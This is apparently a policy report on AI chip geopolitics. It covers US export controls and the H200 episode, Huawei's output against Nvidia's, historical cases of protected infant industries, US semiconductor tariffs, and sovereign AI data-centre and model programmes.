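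According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, and applications to ship them to China from elsewhere still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to pass through the United States on their way to China, and the US government collects a 25% duty when they do.

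In July, American officials were licensing more buyers for Nvidia's H200 chip, but deliveries remained negligible (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under Chinese import licences. Washington had licensed up to 100,000 for each company, but most had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November, about 600,000 H200s were stored in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping them. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter.

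An H200 has more and faster memory than an H100, but does arithmetic at the same speed. Analysts use the H100, an older Nvidia chip, as a unit of computing power. The chips waiting in Hong Kong therefore have about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei will produce in all of 2026. Beijing was willing to do without that computing power, at least for a time, to protect the market for Chinese chips.

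The United States has meanwhile tightened its rules for chip factories. In 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC by ordering through another company, Sophgo. American rules now treat advanced chips from unapproved designers as restricted data-centre chips unless the chip factories or packaging firms can prove otherwise. The rule of 19 November 2026 gives them fewer ways to do so, according to Morrison Foerster.

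### What China can make in 2026

Huawei trails Nvidia by more in computing power than in number of chips. Its 1.5 million accelerators are a quarter of Nvidia's number, but they are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, about 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper that argues for keeping the export controls, arrived at a similar ratio. Even under its generous assumption that Huawei would build two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, Huawei's computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia is growing faster. Other Chinese designers add little. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of China's production, which would put the country's total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of Nvidia's output.

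Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at about half an H100, based on calculations with 8-bit numbers, while Tom's Hardware places one version of it between the H100 and the H200. The higher rating probably reflects the Ascend's ability to do twice as many calculations with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers. The H100 does not support the 4-bit format directly. By either estimate, the Ascend is well behind Nvidia's current B300, which does nearly seven times as much 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027.

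Huawei tries to compensate by linking many more chips into one system. It is due to ship a system of up to 8,192 accelerators at the end of 2026, while an Nvidia rack links 72. Huawei's existing 384-accelerator system draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia one, according to Tom's Hardware. In the new system, data may have to cross several shared links to reach a distant chip, so performance will depend heavily on how well the software places related work on nearby chips.

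Even this output depends on foreign parts. Epoch AI estimates how Huawei will obtain memory for its 2026 production:

| Memory | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Samsung stacks bought before the controls, and stacks smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Stacks smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The 430,000 accelerators in the second row are the older 910C, which is more powerful than the 950 at ordinary arithmetic, so the third of Huawei's chips that use foreign memory provide more than two-fifths of its computing power. Many 910C chips also contain processors that TSMC made. The estimate for Chinese high-bandwidth memory may be too high if, as Downing reports, nobody in China yet makes it in volume. The estimate for smuggling is a guess based on the sales figures of two distributors.

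Huawei has told some customers that its next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use Samsung and SK hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves, according to a report in The Information summarised in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). The report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, and both Korean companies say they follow the export rules. One broker quoted $4,000 a unit, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is one stack, the four stacks in an Ascend 950DT would cost $16,000, while Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for the whole accelerator. Huawei has raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing tight supplies of components, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

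Chinese chip factories also depend on foreign machines. SMIC still prints its advanced chips on ASML's older equipment, and the tools for joining dies come largely from firms such as Besi in the Netherlands, EV Group in Austria and DISCO in Japan. Existing lines need spare parts and maintenance, but they would not stop immediately if China could no longer buy new machines. A cut-off of memory would have a faster effect, reducing production as soon as stocks ran out.

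China is much closer to independence in chips for running AI models than in chips for training them. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, about half the number that Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make this year. Leading Chinese laboratories still train their models largely on Nvidia chips. Huawei is also looking for customers in Malaysia and Egypt, but other countries can hardly count on it as a second supplier while it cannot meet demand at home.

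Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would make the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so the total gap is nearly 200-fold. By 2028, the memory gap should shrink to 11-fold, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should grow to 9-fold. The total gap would still be about 100-fold, with Huawei's weaker processors contributing about as much as its scarce memory.

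After that, the outlook for China improves. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, at least half of what Nvidia makes in 2026. That may be enough for a country that wants to run its hospitals, ministries and factories on domestic chips, even if Nvidia is far ahead by then.

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack one layer of processor circuits on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The company reports that in a 2026 phone chip, this fit 54% more transistors into the same area and cut power use by 41%. Accelerators are harder to stack because they are larger and run hotter. If a factory bonds whole wafers before testing them, a stack works only if both of its dies happen to work. At the defect rate in the earlier example, about half of stacked phone chips would work, but under 2% of stacks of 800-square-millimetre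 dies would. Bonding only dies that have passed a test avoids most of that loss, and American rules do not cover the machines for doing so. Huawei plans its first stacked accelerator for 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to ship one.

### Did the controls slow China or speed up its substitution?

The case that export controls slowed China is strongest for chipmaking machines and memory. Huawei had 5-nanometre phone processors from TSMC in 2020, before American rules ended that supply. Six years later, SMIC's best process is still less dense than the one TSMC used for those chips. Huawei can't build as many accelerators as it could sell because it is short of high-bandwidth memory, and that shortage is largely a result of the controls. Epoch AI concludes that the controls have made it harder, slower and more expensive for Huawei to compete, but have not stopped it.

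The argument that export controls have instead helped China make its own AI chips rests mainly on demand. Chinese companies once preferred Nvidia's chips and had little reason to put up with Huawei's software. The controls made Nvidia an unreliable supplier and gave Chinese designers a protected market that Beijing alone might have struggled to create. TrendForce, a research firm cited by Tom's Hardware, projected that domestic suppliers would take about half of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026, while that market grew by more than 60%. Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips. Epoch AI also sees a possible feedback loop, in which Chinese laboratories short of Nvidia chips find faults in Huawei's software and help fix them. The loop is weak for now because the laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can.

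The H200 decision is close to a test of whether export controls were the main reason for China's substitution. If they were, lifting some of them should have brought Chinese buyers back. Chinese companies did want the chips, as Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales in one quarter shows, but Beijing restricted the imports. Supporters of the controls can argue that China would have pursued self-reliance anyway, since its chip fund dates from 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rules. Critics can reply that four years of restrictions had convinced Beijing never to depend on Nvidia again. The episode fits both accounts, but it does show that selling chips to China again no longer guarantees that China will stay dependent on them.

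Much of the remaining disagreement comes from whether people measure domestic firms' share of the Chinese market, which has grown large, or China's output of computing power, which has fallen further behind Nvidia's. The evidence supports the controls on chipmaking machines and memory more strongly than those on finished chips, because banning chip sales sends customers to Huawei, while the other controls keep Huawei from serving them. The delay from the machine and memory controls is worth most to Washington if the next few years of AI development matter more than the years after 2030, when China may have a supply chain that the United States can no longer interrupt.

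### Factories in the United States, Japan and Europe

The United States pairs its export controls with domestic subsidies, and BIS told GAO that it regards the two as parts of a single policy. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $52 billion, according to NDTV's *A Timeline Of How The US-China Microchip War Escalated* (2025). Japan and the European Union have their own programmes, with different aims.

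| | Money | Process and date | Share of need met |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $52 billion under the CHIPS Act; TSMC received $6.6 billion in grants and plans to invest $165 billion in Arizona | 4 nm since late 2024; 3 nm planned for 2027; 2 nm by about 2030 | TSMC plans to have about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and below in Arizona eventually |
| Japan (Rapidus) | About ¥2.9 trillion in planned state support to fiscal 2027 | 2 nm; working test transistors in July 2025; mass production planned for fiscal 2027 | None until mass production begins |
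| European Union | €43 billion target for public and private money under the Chips Act of 2023 | 12 to 28 nm at TSMC's Dresden plant, planned for the end of 2027 | 11.7% of the world market for all chips forecast for 2030, against a target of 20%; almost no accelerators |
| China | 344 billion yuan in the third round of its chip fund | 5 to 7 nm class, in production | About half of its market for high-end AI chips, partly with foreign memory |

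The United States already has the leading designers of accelerators, so its main weakness is where the factories are. TSMC's plant in Arizona solves part of that problem. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC displayed the first wafer made there for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator, but the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant nearby and aims to open it in 2028. Until such plants are running, a war or earthquake in Taiwan could hold up accelerators whose processors were made in Arizona. TSMC is a Taiwanese company and does most of its research in Taiwan.

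Japan is attempting something harder. Rapidus, founded in 2022, chose 2-nanometre chips as its first commercial product, using technology from the American company IBM and lithography machines from ASML. Its difficulty may be finding customers. By the earlier calculation, a good factory gets about 14,000 large accelerators from 1,000 wafers, so a country that wanted 100,000 a year would need about 7,000 wafers. A plant processing 25,000 wafers a month could supply those in little more than a week. National demand for accelerators therefore cannot keep a leading-edge factory busy. The factory must win orders from abroad or from makers of other chips, in competition with TSMC, or the state must pay for idle machines.

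The European Union has chosen less advanced processes, which suit its carmakers and industrial firms better than its AI companies. In July 2025, Intel cancelled the Union's most ambitious project, a planned plant in Magdeburg that was to receive about €10 billion in German aid. The European Court of Auditors cited the European Commission's forecast of 11.7% that year when it warned that the Union would miss its target. The auditors also found that the Commission controlled only about 5% of the money expected under the programme. National governments and companies controlled most of the rest.

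Memory is a gap in all three programmes. Micron is American, but it has made the DRAM dies for its high-bandwidth memory mainly in Taiwan and Japan. Europe has had no large DRAM maker since Germany's Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009.

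## Do tariffs and import bans build a self-sufficient industry?

Tariffs and import bans rarely build a self-sufficient industry when they are the main tool. Brazil and the Soviet bloc closed their computer markets and got machines that were expensive and years out of date. South Korea and Taiwan built leading chip industries with heavy state support, but they sold most of their output abroad. The United States has had a 25% tariff on some advanced AI chips since January 2026, but it exempts chips for American data centres, so it has had little effect so far on the cost of computing or the case for building factories.

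### The infant-industry argument

The standard defence of protection, which goes back to Alexander Hamilton and Friedrich List, is that a new industry has high costs because it lacks experience, so a government should keep imports out until local firms have learned enough to compete. The argument holds only if costs fall with cumulative output, private investors will not bear the early losses, and the government later removes the protection.

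Economists usually write the fall in costs as

c(Q) = c₁Q^(−b)

where Q is everything a firm has made so far, c₁ is the cost of the first unit and b sets the speed of learning. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated this for memory chips in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), using data on seven generations of DRAM, the standard type, from 1974 to 1992. Costs fell by about 20% each time a firm's cumulative output doubled, which makes b about 0.32.

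Suppose a closed home market gives a newcomer 2% of world output, and one established firm makes the rest. By this formula, the newcomer's costs are 3.5 times the established firm's. If the newcomer exports and reaches 10% of world output, its costs are still twice as high. But Irwin and Klenow also found that firms learn about a third as much from a rival's chip as from one of their own. With that included, the newcomer's costs are only about 40% higher at 2% of world output and 30% higher at 10%. A firm that makes old designs, or that sanctions have isolated, probably learns less from its rivals.

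Experience with one generation of memory chips helped little with the next. Newcomers can therefore join at the start of a new generation without much of a handicap. But this also weakens the case for protection, because a government that has paid for a firm to master one generation may have to pay again a few years later.

If an industry will eventually earn enough to repay its early losses, investors should be willing to fund them, as the economist Robert Baldwin argued in 1969, so the government needs a reason to think they won't. One possible reason is that rivals pick up some of the knowledge for free. Irwin and Klenow's results support this, but they also found that knowledge passed between firms in different countries as easily as between firms in the same one, so a country that pays for learning shares the benefit with foreigners. Another possible reason is that few investors will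 risk the $20 billion or more that a leading-edge factory costs. That is plausible for chips, but it supports grants or loans rather than tariffs, because a tariff raises prices for users and provides no money until the factory has something to sell.

Protection must also end, and the later gains must at least cover its cost. If a country pays an extra $1 billion a year for ten years, the total with 7% interest is $13.8 billion, and the industry must then yield nearly $1 billion a year indefinitely to break even. Ending protection is hard because protected firms have money and employees who vote. It is even harder in chips, because a firm that takes five years to reach today's frontier will by then be behind again.

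A government that fears being cut off from foreign suppliers may want to keep protection permanently. Paying more for domestic supply can be reasonable, but the infant-industry argument justifies only temporary protection, so the government has to show that a domestic factory is better insurance than a stockpile or a second supplier.

### Two closed computer markets

In the late 1970s, Brazil began reserving its small-computer market for Brazilian-owned firms, leaving mainframes to IBM and other foreign companies. A 1984 law extended the reservation until October 1992. By the late 1980s, local firms had more than half of the country's computer market, and Brazil had many more hardware engineers than before. To cope with high inflation, Brazilian banks worked with local manufacturers on unusually advanced automation.

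While Brazil reserved its market for domestic computer makers, buyers commonly paid two to three times the foreign price for a comparable personal computer, and smuggling was widespread. In *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry* (1995), Eduardo Luzio and Shane Greenstein compared prices for a given level of performance and found that Brazilian machines improved quickly, but so did everyone else's, and Brazil never caught up. When the reservation ended, most of the manufacturers turned to assembling or selling foreign designs.

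Brazil's restrictions also led to a trade dispute with the United States. In November 1987, after Brazil refused to allow sales of Microsoft's operating system, the Reagan administration announced 100% tariffs on $105 million of Brazilian exports, though it never collected them. Brazil's present government has taken the opposite approach to AI, issuing a temporary measure in September 2025 to suspend taxes on data-centre equipment, including imports with no Brazilian equivalent.

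The Soviet bloc was more thoroughly closed, both by its own planning and by a Western embargo. In the late 1960s Moscow decided to base its main family of computers, the Unified System, on IBM's System/360 so that it could run IBM's large library of software. This meant neglecting Soviet designs such as the BESM-6, a capable machine of 1967. IBM delivered its first System/360 in 1965, but the first Unified System machines came out in 1972, when IBM was already selling the successor. Soviet and allied factories made more than 15,000 of these computers, and they were useful. But a country that starts copying a foreign machine only after it appears stays behind by at least the time the copying takes.

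East Germany tried the same with chips. According to its planners, a 256-kilobit memory chip cost 534 East German marks to make, while the world price was four or five West German marks. Even at the planners' internal rate of 4.4 East German marks to one West German mark, the domestic chip cost more than 20 times the world price. Buyers had no choice, so the cost did not stop production.

### Protection that worked, at a price

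The best evidence for protection comes from Japan, where chipmakers in the 1970s sold to a home market largely closed to American firms. In *Market Access and International Competition* (1988), Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman simulated competition in 16-kilobit memory chips. In their model, Japanese firms became competitive exporters only because the closed market gave them enough volume to lower their costs. Japan as a whole was still worse off in the model, because higher chip prices cost its buyers more than its producers gained. The result depends on a simplified model fitted to one product, but it shows that protection can create an industry and still leave the country worse off.

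By the mid-1980s Japanese companies dominated the memory chip market, and most American producers, including Intel, had stopped making DRAM. Under the US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement of September 1986, Japan agreed to stop its companies from selling chips below cost-based prices in the United States and other countries. A side letter set out the expectation that foreign firms would win 20% of Japan's chip market within five years, about twice their share at the time. In April 1987 the United States put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, saying that Japan had not complied.

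Foreign firms reached the 20% share at the end of 1992. Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996) describes how the price rules turned American computer makers against the agreement. Memory became scarce and expensive in 1987 and 1988, and Japanese producers collected much of the extra profit. The higher prices did not bring most American companies back into memory production. In 1989 a group of computer and chip companies planned a joint memory manufacturer, US Memories, but the plan collapsed in January 1990 when too few computer makers would invest. By then memory prices had fallen, and computer makers could buy the chips more cheaply elsewhere. The 1991 renewal of the agreement dropped the price floors.

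The agreement helped newcomers from South Korea rather than the United States. These companies had just begun to make the same chips and were not bound by the floors on Japanese prices.

### South Korea and Taiwan

Samsung committed to memory chips in 1983, licensing a design from Micron. Its other businesses and cheap state-directed credit covered several years of losses. The government also organised joint research on 4-megabit chips by Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar, and paid more than half the cost. Samsung became the world's largest DRAM maker in the early 1990s. Closing the home market to imports would have helped it little, because South Korea had few buyers of memory chips.

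Taiwan began with a public research institute, ITRI, which licensed chip technology from the American company RCA in 1976 and trained a generation of engineers. When TSMC was set up in 1987, the government provided about 48% of the capital and the Dutch company Philips 27.5%. Private investors were reluctant, which is the situation the infant-industry argument describes. Most of TSMC's customers were American. Intel, an early customer, made TSMC fix a long list of faults in its process before placing orders.

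Korea and Taiwan supported their chipmakers for years, as Brazil did. The clearest difference is that Korean and Taiwanese firms sold to foreign customers, who could refuse to buy. This gave the firms a reason to cut costs and gave their governments a reliable measure of progress. Exporting also gave the firms more volume than their home markets could. In Brazil, an official who saw sales rising could not easily tell whether the machines were improving or customers had no choice.

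Exports alone do not explain why South Korea and Taiwan succeeded. Both were American allies with access to American technology and customers, which the Soviet bloc lacked. Samsung was also lucky that the 1986 agreement raised the price of its rivals' chips. Taiwan's memory makers exported as well, yet they ran up huge losses in the slump that began in 2007, and most never became leaders.

Anyone trying to repeat this with AI chips would need foreign governments to let companies in their countries buy the chips. That is less likely if many countries protect their markets at once. Rapidus, for example, cannot fill its factory without foreign orders.

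### What retaliation cost in the 1930s

The Smoot–Hawley Act, which President Hoover signed on 17 June 1930, is the standard warning about how other countries respond to tariffs. It was first meant to help farmers, but members of Congress traded votes until it also covered a wide range of industrial goods. It raised the average American tariff on dutiable imports by about six percentage points.

*The Smoot-Hawley Trade War* (Mitchener, Wandschneider and O'Rourke, 2021) used quarterly trade figures for 99 countries to compare those that retaliated or protested with those that did neither, controlling for each country's economic conditions in each quarter. American exports to retaliators fell by 28–33%, and those to countries that only protested fell by 15–22%. (The version published in 2022 gives 28–32% for retaliators.) The countries that retaliated or protested bought most of America's exports,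 as VoxEU's *The ghost of Smoot-Hawley* notes.

Many retaliators had signed treaties that forbade them to single out American goods. They seem to have avoided this restriction by raising tariffs on the products that mattered most to the United States, especially cars. American exports of these products to retaliating countries fell by a further 33%. Retaliation also reduced the retaliators' own gains from trade by roughly 8–17%.

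This evidence does not show that the tariff caused the collapse of world trade. Irwin estimated that American imports would have fallen by 31.9% between mid-1930 and mid-1932 even with unchanged tariff rates, because incomes were collapsing. They actually fell by 41.2%. The retaliation study addresses the narrower question of how much business a country loses with the partners it has provoked, which is more useful for chips. A country that taxes imported chips may lose access to the foreign customers its own chipmakers need, and its trading partners can also retaliate in other ways. In April 2025 China answered American tariffs partly by requiring licences to export seven rare earths, some of which chip and electronics makers use.

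### America's chip tariffs

The Commerce Department began investigating chip imports in April 2025 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The resulting proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), estimates that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully makes only about 10% of the chips it needs. It imposed a 25% tariff from 15 January 2026, with no end date.

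The tariff applies only to chips within two narrow ranges of processing power and memory speed, and to products that contain them. Even these are exempt if they are for data centres, research, start-ups, public bodies or most other uses in the United States. Washington collects the tariff on H200s bound for China, and White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* infers that it is aimed at those chips and AMD's MI325X. Nvidia has now stopped the H200 shipments, so the tariff may apply to very little.

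Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that computer processing units worth $143.2 billion entered the United States in the first half of 2026 with almost no duty paid. The current tariff therefore gives no protection to a company deciding where to make chips for American data centres, and only the threat of a wider tariff could affect its plans.

The proclamation announced such a tariff as a possible second phase, along with reduced duties for companies that invest in American production. The Commerce Department was due to report on the data-centre market by 1 July so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff, but it had published nothing by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). On 2 September Lutnick promised that companies producing in the United States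 would pay no tariffs and warned others to expect them (*Lutnick*, The Korea Times, 2026).

A separate set of tariffs may arrive sooner. On 25 November USTR (2026), the office of the US Trade Representative, found that 14 economies had excess manufacturing capacity that harmed American commerce. The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026) gives a ceiling of 15% for South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, Switzerland and the European Union, with nothing taking effect before a hearing on 25 January 2027. The draft list for Taiwan leaves out chips and servers but includes some of the parts that go into a data centre, as 羅 (2026), in *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免*, explains:

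| Import from Taiwan | Section 232 chip tariff in force | November proposal |
|---|---|---|
| H200 or MI325X passing through to China | 25% | No added duty |
| The same chips for an American data centre | None | No added duty |
| Other accelerators and complete servers | None | No added duty |
| Power supplies, batteries, fans and heat exchangers shipped separately | None | 15%, or up to 25% under an alternative plan |

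This would work against domestic production. A company would pay no duty on an imported server rack if it arrived finished, but would pay duty on power supplies and fans imported to assemble the rack in Texas. Another measure could have a similar effect. In August the White House set price floors and a 15% tariff on products made from polysilicon, the raw material for chips and solar panels, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump unveils trade actions to compete with China on solar and chips* (2026). If these cover the silicon wafers that chipmakers buy, they will raise costs for the factories the government wants to attract.

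### What a wider tariff would do

The main estimate of the cost comes from CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026). CCIA is a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, so it has an interest in a high figure. It calculates that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would act like a 15.6% tax on building a data centre, which implies that chips and servers make up a little over 60% of the cost. It estimates that the tariff would put at risk about $900 billion of planned American investment from 2027 to 2031, or $180 billion a year.

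The 15.6% is more reliable because it is mostly arithmetic. It assumes that American buyers would pay the whole duty, and Mitchener and colleagues cite research finding that buyers bore almost all of the cost of the 2018 and 2019 tariffs. The $900 billion depends on how many projects investors would cancel, which nobody has observed. The association's June estimate was half as large, at $90 billion a year, and the association attributes the increase to a new forecast period and a larger building boom.

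A tariff could also push data centres abroad. Stan notes that a tariff on whole servers would affect decisions about where to build. An operator could put the same machines in Canada or the Gulf without paying the duty and serve American customers from there, leaving the United States with less compute on its own territory.

Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2020 that a new chip factory costs about 30% more to build and run over ten years in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea, so a 25% duty on bare processors would not quite cover the difference. But a duty on a finished accelerator applies to its whole price, most of which pays for design, memory and profit. On a $30,000 accelerator the duty would be $7,500, while the silicon for two large processor dies costs about $700 at a good factory. Nvidia could afford to use a much more expensive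 American factory to avoid that charge. It would also have to move the packaging, since a processor made in Arizona and packaged in Taiwan could face the duty on its return. Until American packaging plants open, most of the charge would be a tax on AI.

The tariff threat has already helped Washington obtain promises of investment. Under an agreement announced in January 2026, Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government is to guarantee another $250 billion in credit. In return, a Taiwanese company building an American chip plant may import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of Section 232 duties during construction, and 1.5 times its capacity afterwards. A company building a plant for 10,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 25,000 a month duty-free during construction. This rewards companies for building American plants,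 but only while the tariff threat lasts.

It is hard to say how many of these factories are due to tariffs. TSMC chose Arizona in 2020 and received its American grant in 2024. It announced the last $100 billion of its $165 billion plan in March 2025, a month before the chip investigation opened, but President Trump had already been threatening chip tariffs for weeks. TSMC also had reason to expand because its largest customers are American and wanted more chips than it could make.

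## What independence do national data centres and models buy?

National data centres and models mainly let a government keep AI running for years after a foreign supplier stops selling to it, provided it has accelerators on its own soil, an operator it can direct and a copy of a model. It will still struggle to replace the chips when they wear out, and it is unlikely to train a model as good as the best American ones. Many national programmes don't provide even this protection, because an American company runs the machines.

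Few governments can afford a leading-edge chip factory like Japan's Rapidus. Many more have bought foreign chips, put them in a domestic data centre and paid for a national model.

### How many countries are building

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of sovereign AI projects. Its *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Governments launched 41 of them in the first half of 2026, and 80% of those were infrastructure, such as data centres and schemes that give researchers computing time. Over the whole period, infrastructure makes up 59% of projects, models 32% and datasets 9%, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*.

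The total is a better measure of how many governments are trying than of how much computing power they have. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) counts a project only if the government makes a material contribution under a documented commitment, the project has a stated strategic purpose, and it involves real AI hardware, models or data. Where budgets are public, the minimum contribution is $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for a model or dataset. A $2 million cluster therefore counts the same as Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion government cloud. Forty percent of the countries have just one project. The ten largest spenders account for about 90% of the disclosed money, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan for nearly two-thirds. These sums include both announced plans and money already spent.

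CNAS counts a project only if the hardware is in the country or region, but the operator can be foreign. Abu Dhabi's cloud qualifies although Oracle, an American company, runs it. CNAS also leaves out the United States, China, private projects without government backing, and purchases of ordinary commercial AI services, so a government that signed contracts with three foreign providers and built nothing would not appear, however well it had spread its risk.

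Of about 63 national model projects, 25 name the model they are based on. Most of these are fine-tuned versions of foreign open-weight models, meaning that the developers trained an existing model further on their own data. Meta's Llama appears in 14 of them. Alibaba's Qwen has been a base for projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. Another 21 projects trained a model from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024. The rest, over a quarter, don't disclose whether they used an existing model or trained their own. The data therefore support the usual summary, that most national models have foreign foundations, only for projects that name a base.

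### Who runs the machines?

The main national programmes all pass the location test of sovereign compute and all fall short on the chip test. They differ mostly on the third test, which is who operates the machines.

| Programme | Money | Capacity | Operator | Foreign legal reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI campus | About $30 billion | 5 GW planned; buildings for 200 MW finished | Mostly American cloud companies, with a share for G42 | Washington controls new chips and can give orders to the American operators |
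| EU gigafactories | Target above €30 billion; about €1 billion committed | Up to seven sites, with at least 25,000 processors each | Consortia not yet chosen | Washington controls new chips; it gains more reach if American cloud companies join |
| India's public GPU pool | About $1.2 billion for the whole IndiaAI Mission | 38,000 GPUs in early 2026 | 14 cloud providers | Washington controls new chips |
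| Britain's Isambard-AI | £225 million | 5,448 Nvidia chips | University of Bristol | Washington controls new chips |
| South Korea's A.X K1 model | Not disclosed | 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200s | SK Telecom | Washington controls new chips |

The Emirati campus is the largest of these. Khazna, G42's data-centre company, has finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 megawatts and is commissioning them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Chips have arrived more slowly. In November 2025 Washington allowed G42 to buy 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, enough for about 100 megawatts, but by July 2026 it had received only a first batch of unspecified size (Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026)). David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, had promised that American cloud companies would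 own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the country, with a fifth of shipments going to G42 (The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025)).

A July 2026 rule, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), exempts Emirati government agencies and eight American companies from needing a licence for advanced chips. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are exempt only until 6 April 2027. To keep the exemption, they must become American companies by then or apply again. If G42 becomes American, it will keep its easier access to chips but will no longer be a local operator.

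Europe has barely started trying to avoid this outcome. The European Union opened its tender for AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training and running advanced models, on 30 July 2026. Only about €1 billion is committed so far, and the chips will be American, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026). Four of the projects can each receive up to €100 million from the Union at first and up to €400 million more later, according to Agence Europe. Consortia will build and run the sites, and public bodies will buy computing time from them.

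The organisers have since extended the deadlines to 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027 (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). Winners have 18 months from signing to start operating, so the sites probably won't run before 2028. Seven sites with 25,000 processors each would hold 175,000, or about 3% of the accelerators that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

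The tender has conditions on sovereignty, but it is unclear how strictly the organisers will apply them to American cloud companies. The German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) asked them to reject any consortium in which a large non-European cloud provider has a dominant position. Such a rule would reduce competition for the association's members, and would also remove the easiest way for an American order to stop a European site from operating.

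India spreads its pool of chips over 14 cloud providers, mostly Indian companies, and subsidises the price for start-ups and researchers. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) reports that American firms supplied all 38,000 GPUs (the most common type of accelerator) in the pool. A fire or a bankruptcy at one provider would leave most of the pool working, but an American ban on new chips would affect every provider. India is also adding a supercomputer with Emirati money and hardware from the American company Cerebras. The Emirati company G42 is a partner in the project, and Indian rules will govern the machine and its data.

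Britain's newest public supercomputer, Isambard-AI, comes closer to passing the operator test because a British university runs it. In June 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a sovereign compute strategy for home-grown AI start-ups, alongside £1.1 billion for the chip industry (Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026)). Japan is putting more money into a single national model. Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that the government planned to give about ¥1 trillion over five years to a new company whose backers include SoftBank and the AI developer Preferred Networks.

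South Korea has gone further in requiring independent models. Its science ministry runs a competition between teams that must train their own, and in January 2026 it eliminated the team from Naver, an internet company, partly because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. SK Telecom's team bought its own Nvidia H200s, trained its A.X K1 model from scratch and released the weights for anyone to use. The team's consortium includes a Korean chip designer, Rebellions, but it still trained the model on American chips.

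### What a "sovereign cloud" contract covers

Many governments buy AI products marketed as a way to gain independence. Nvidia earns roughly $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue, from what it calls sovereign AI. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026) surveys such products and sorts the "sovereign" clouds that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell into three types, which differ in what would happen if the US government ordered the company to stop serving a country.

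In the simplest type, the American company still owns and runs the cloud but adds controls over the data. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its systems so that it can't read their data. This doesn't keep the service running if the company is ordered to suspend it. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight any such order against their European services in court, which implies that they could receive one. The June 2026 order gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply, so a lawsuit might restore service without preventing the interruption.

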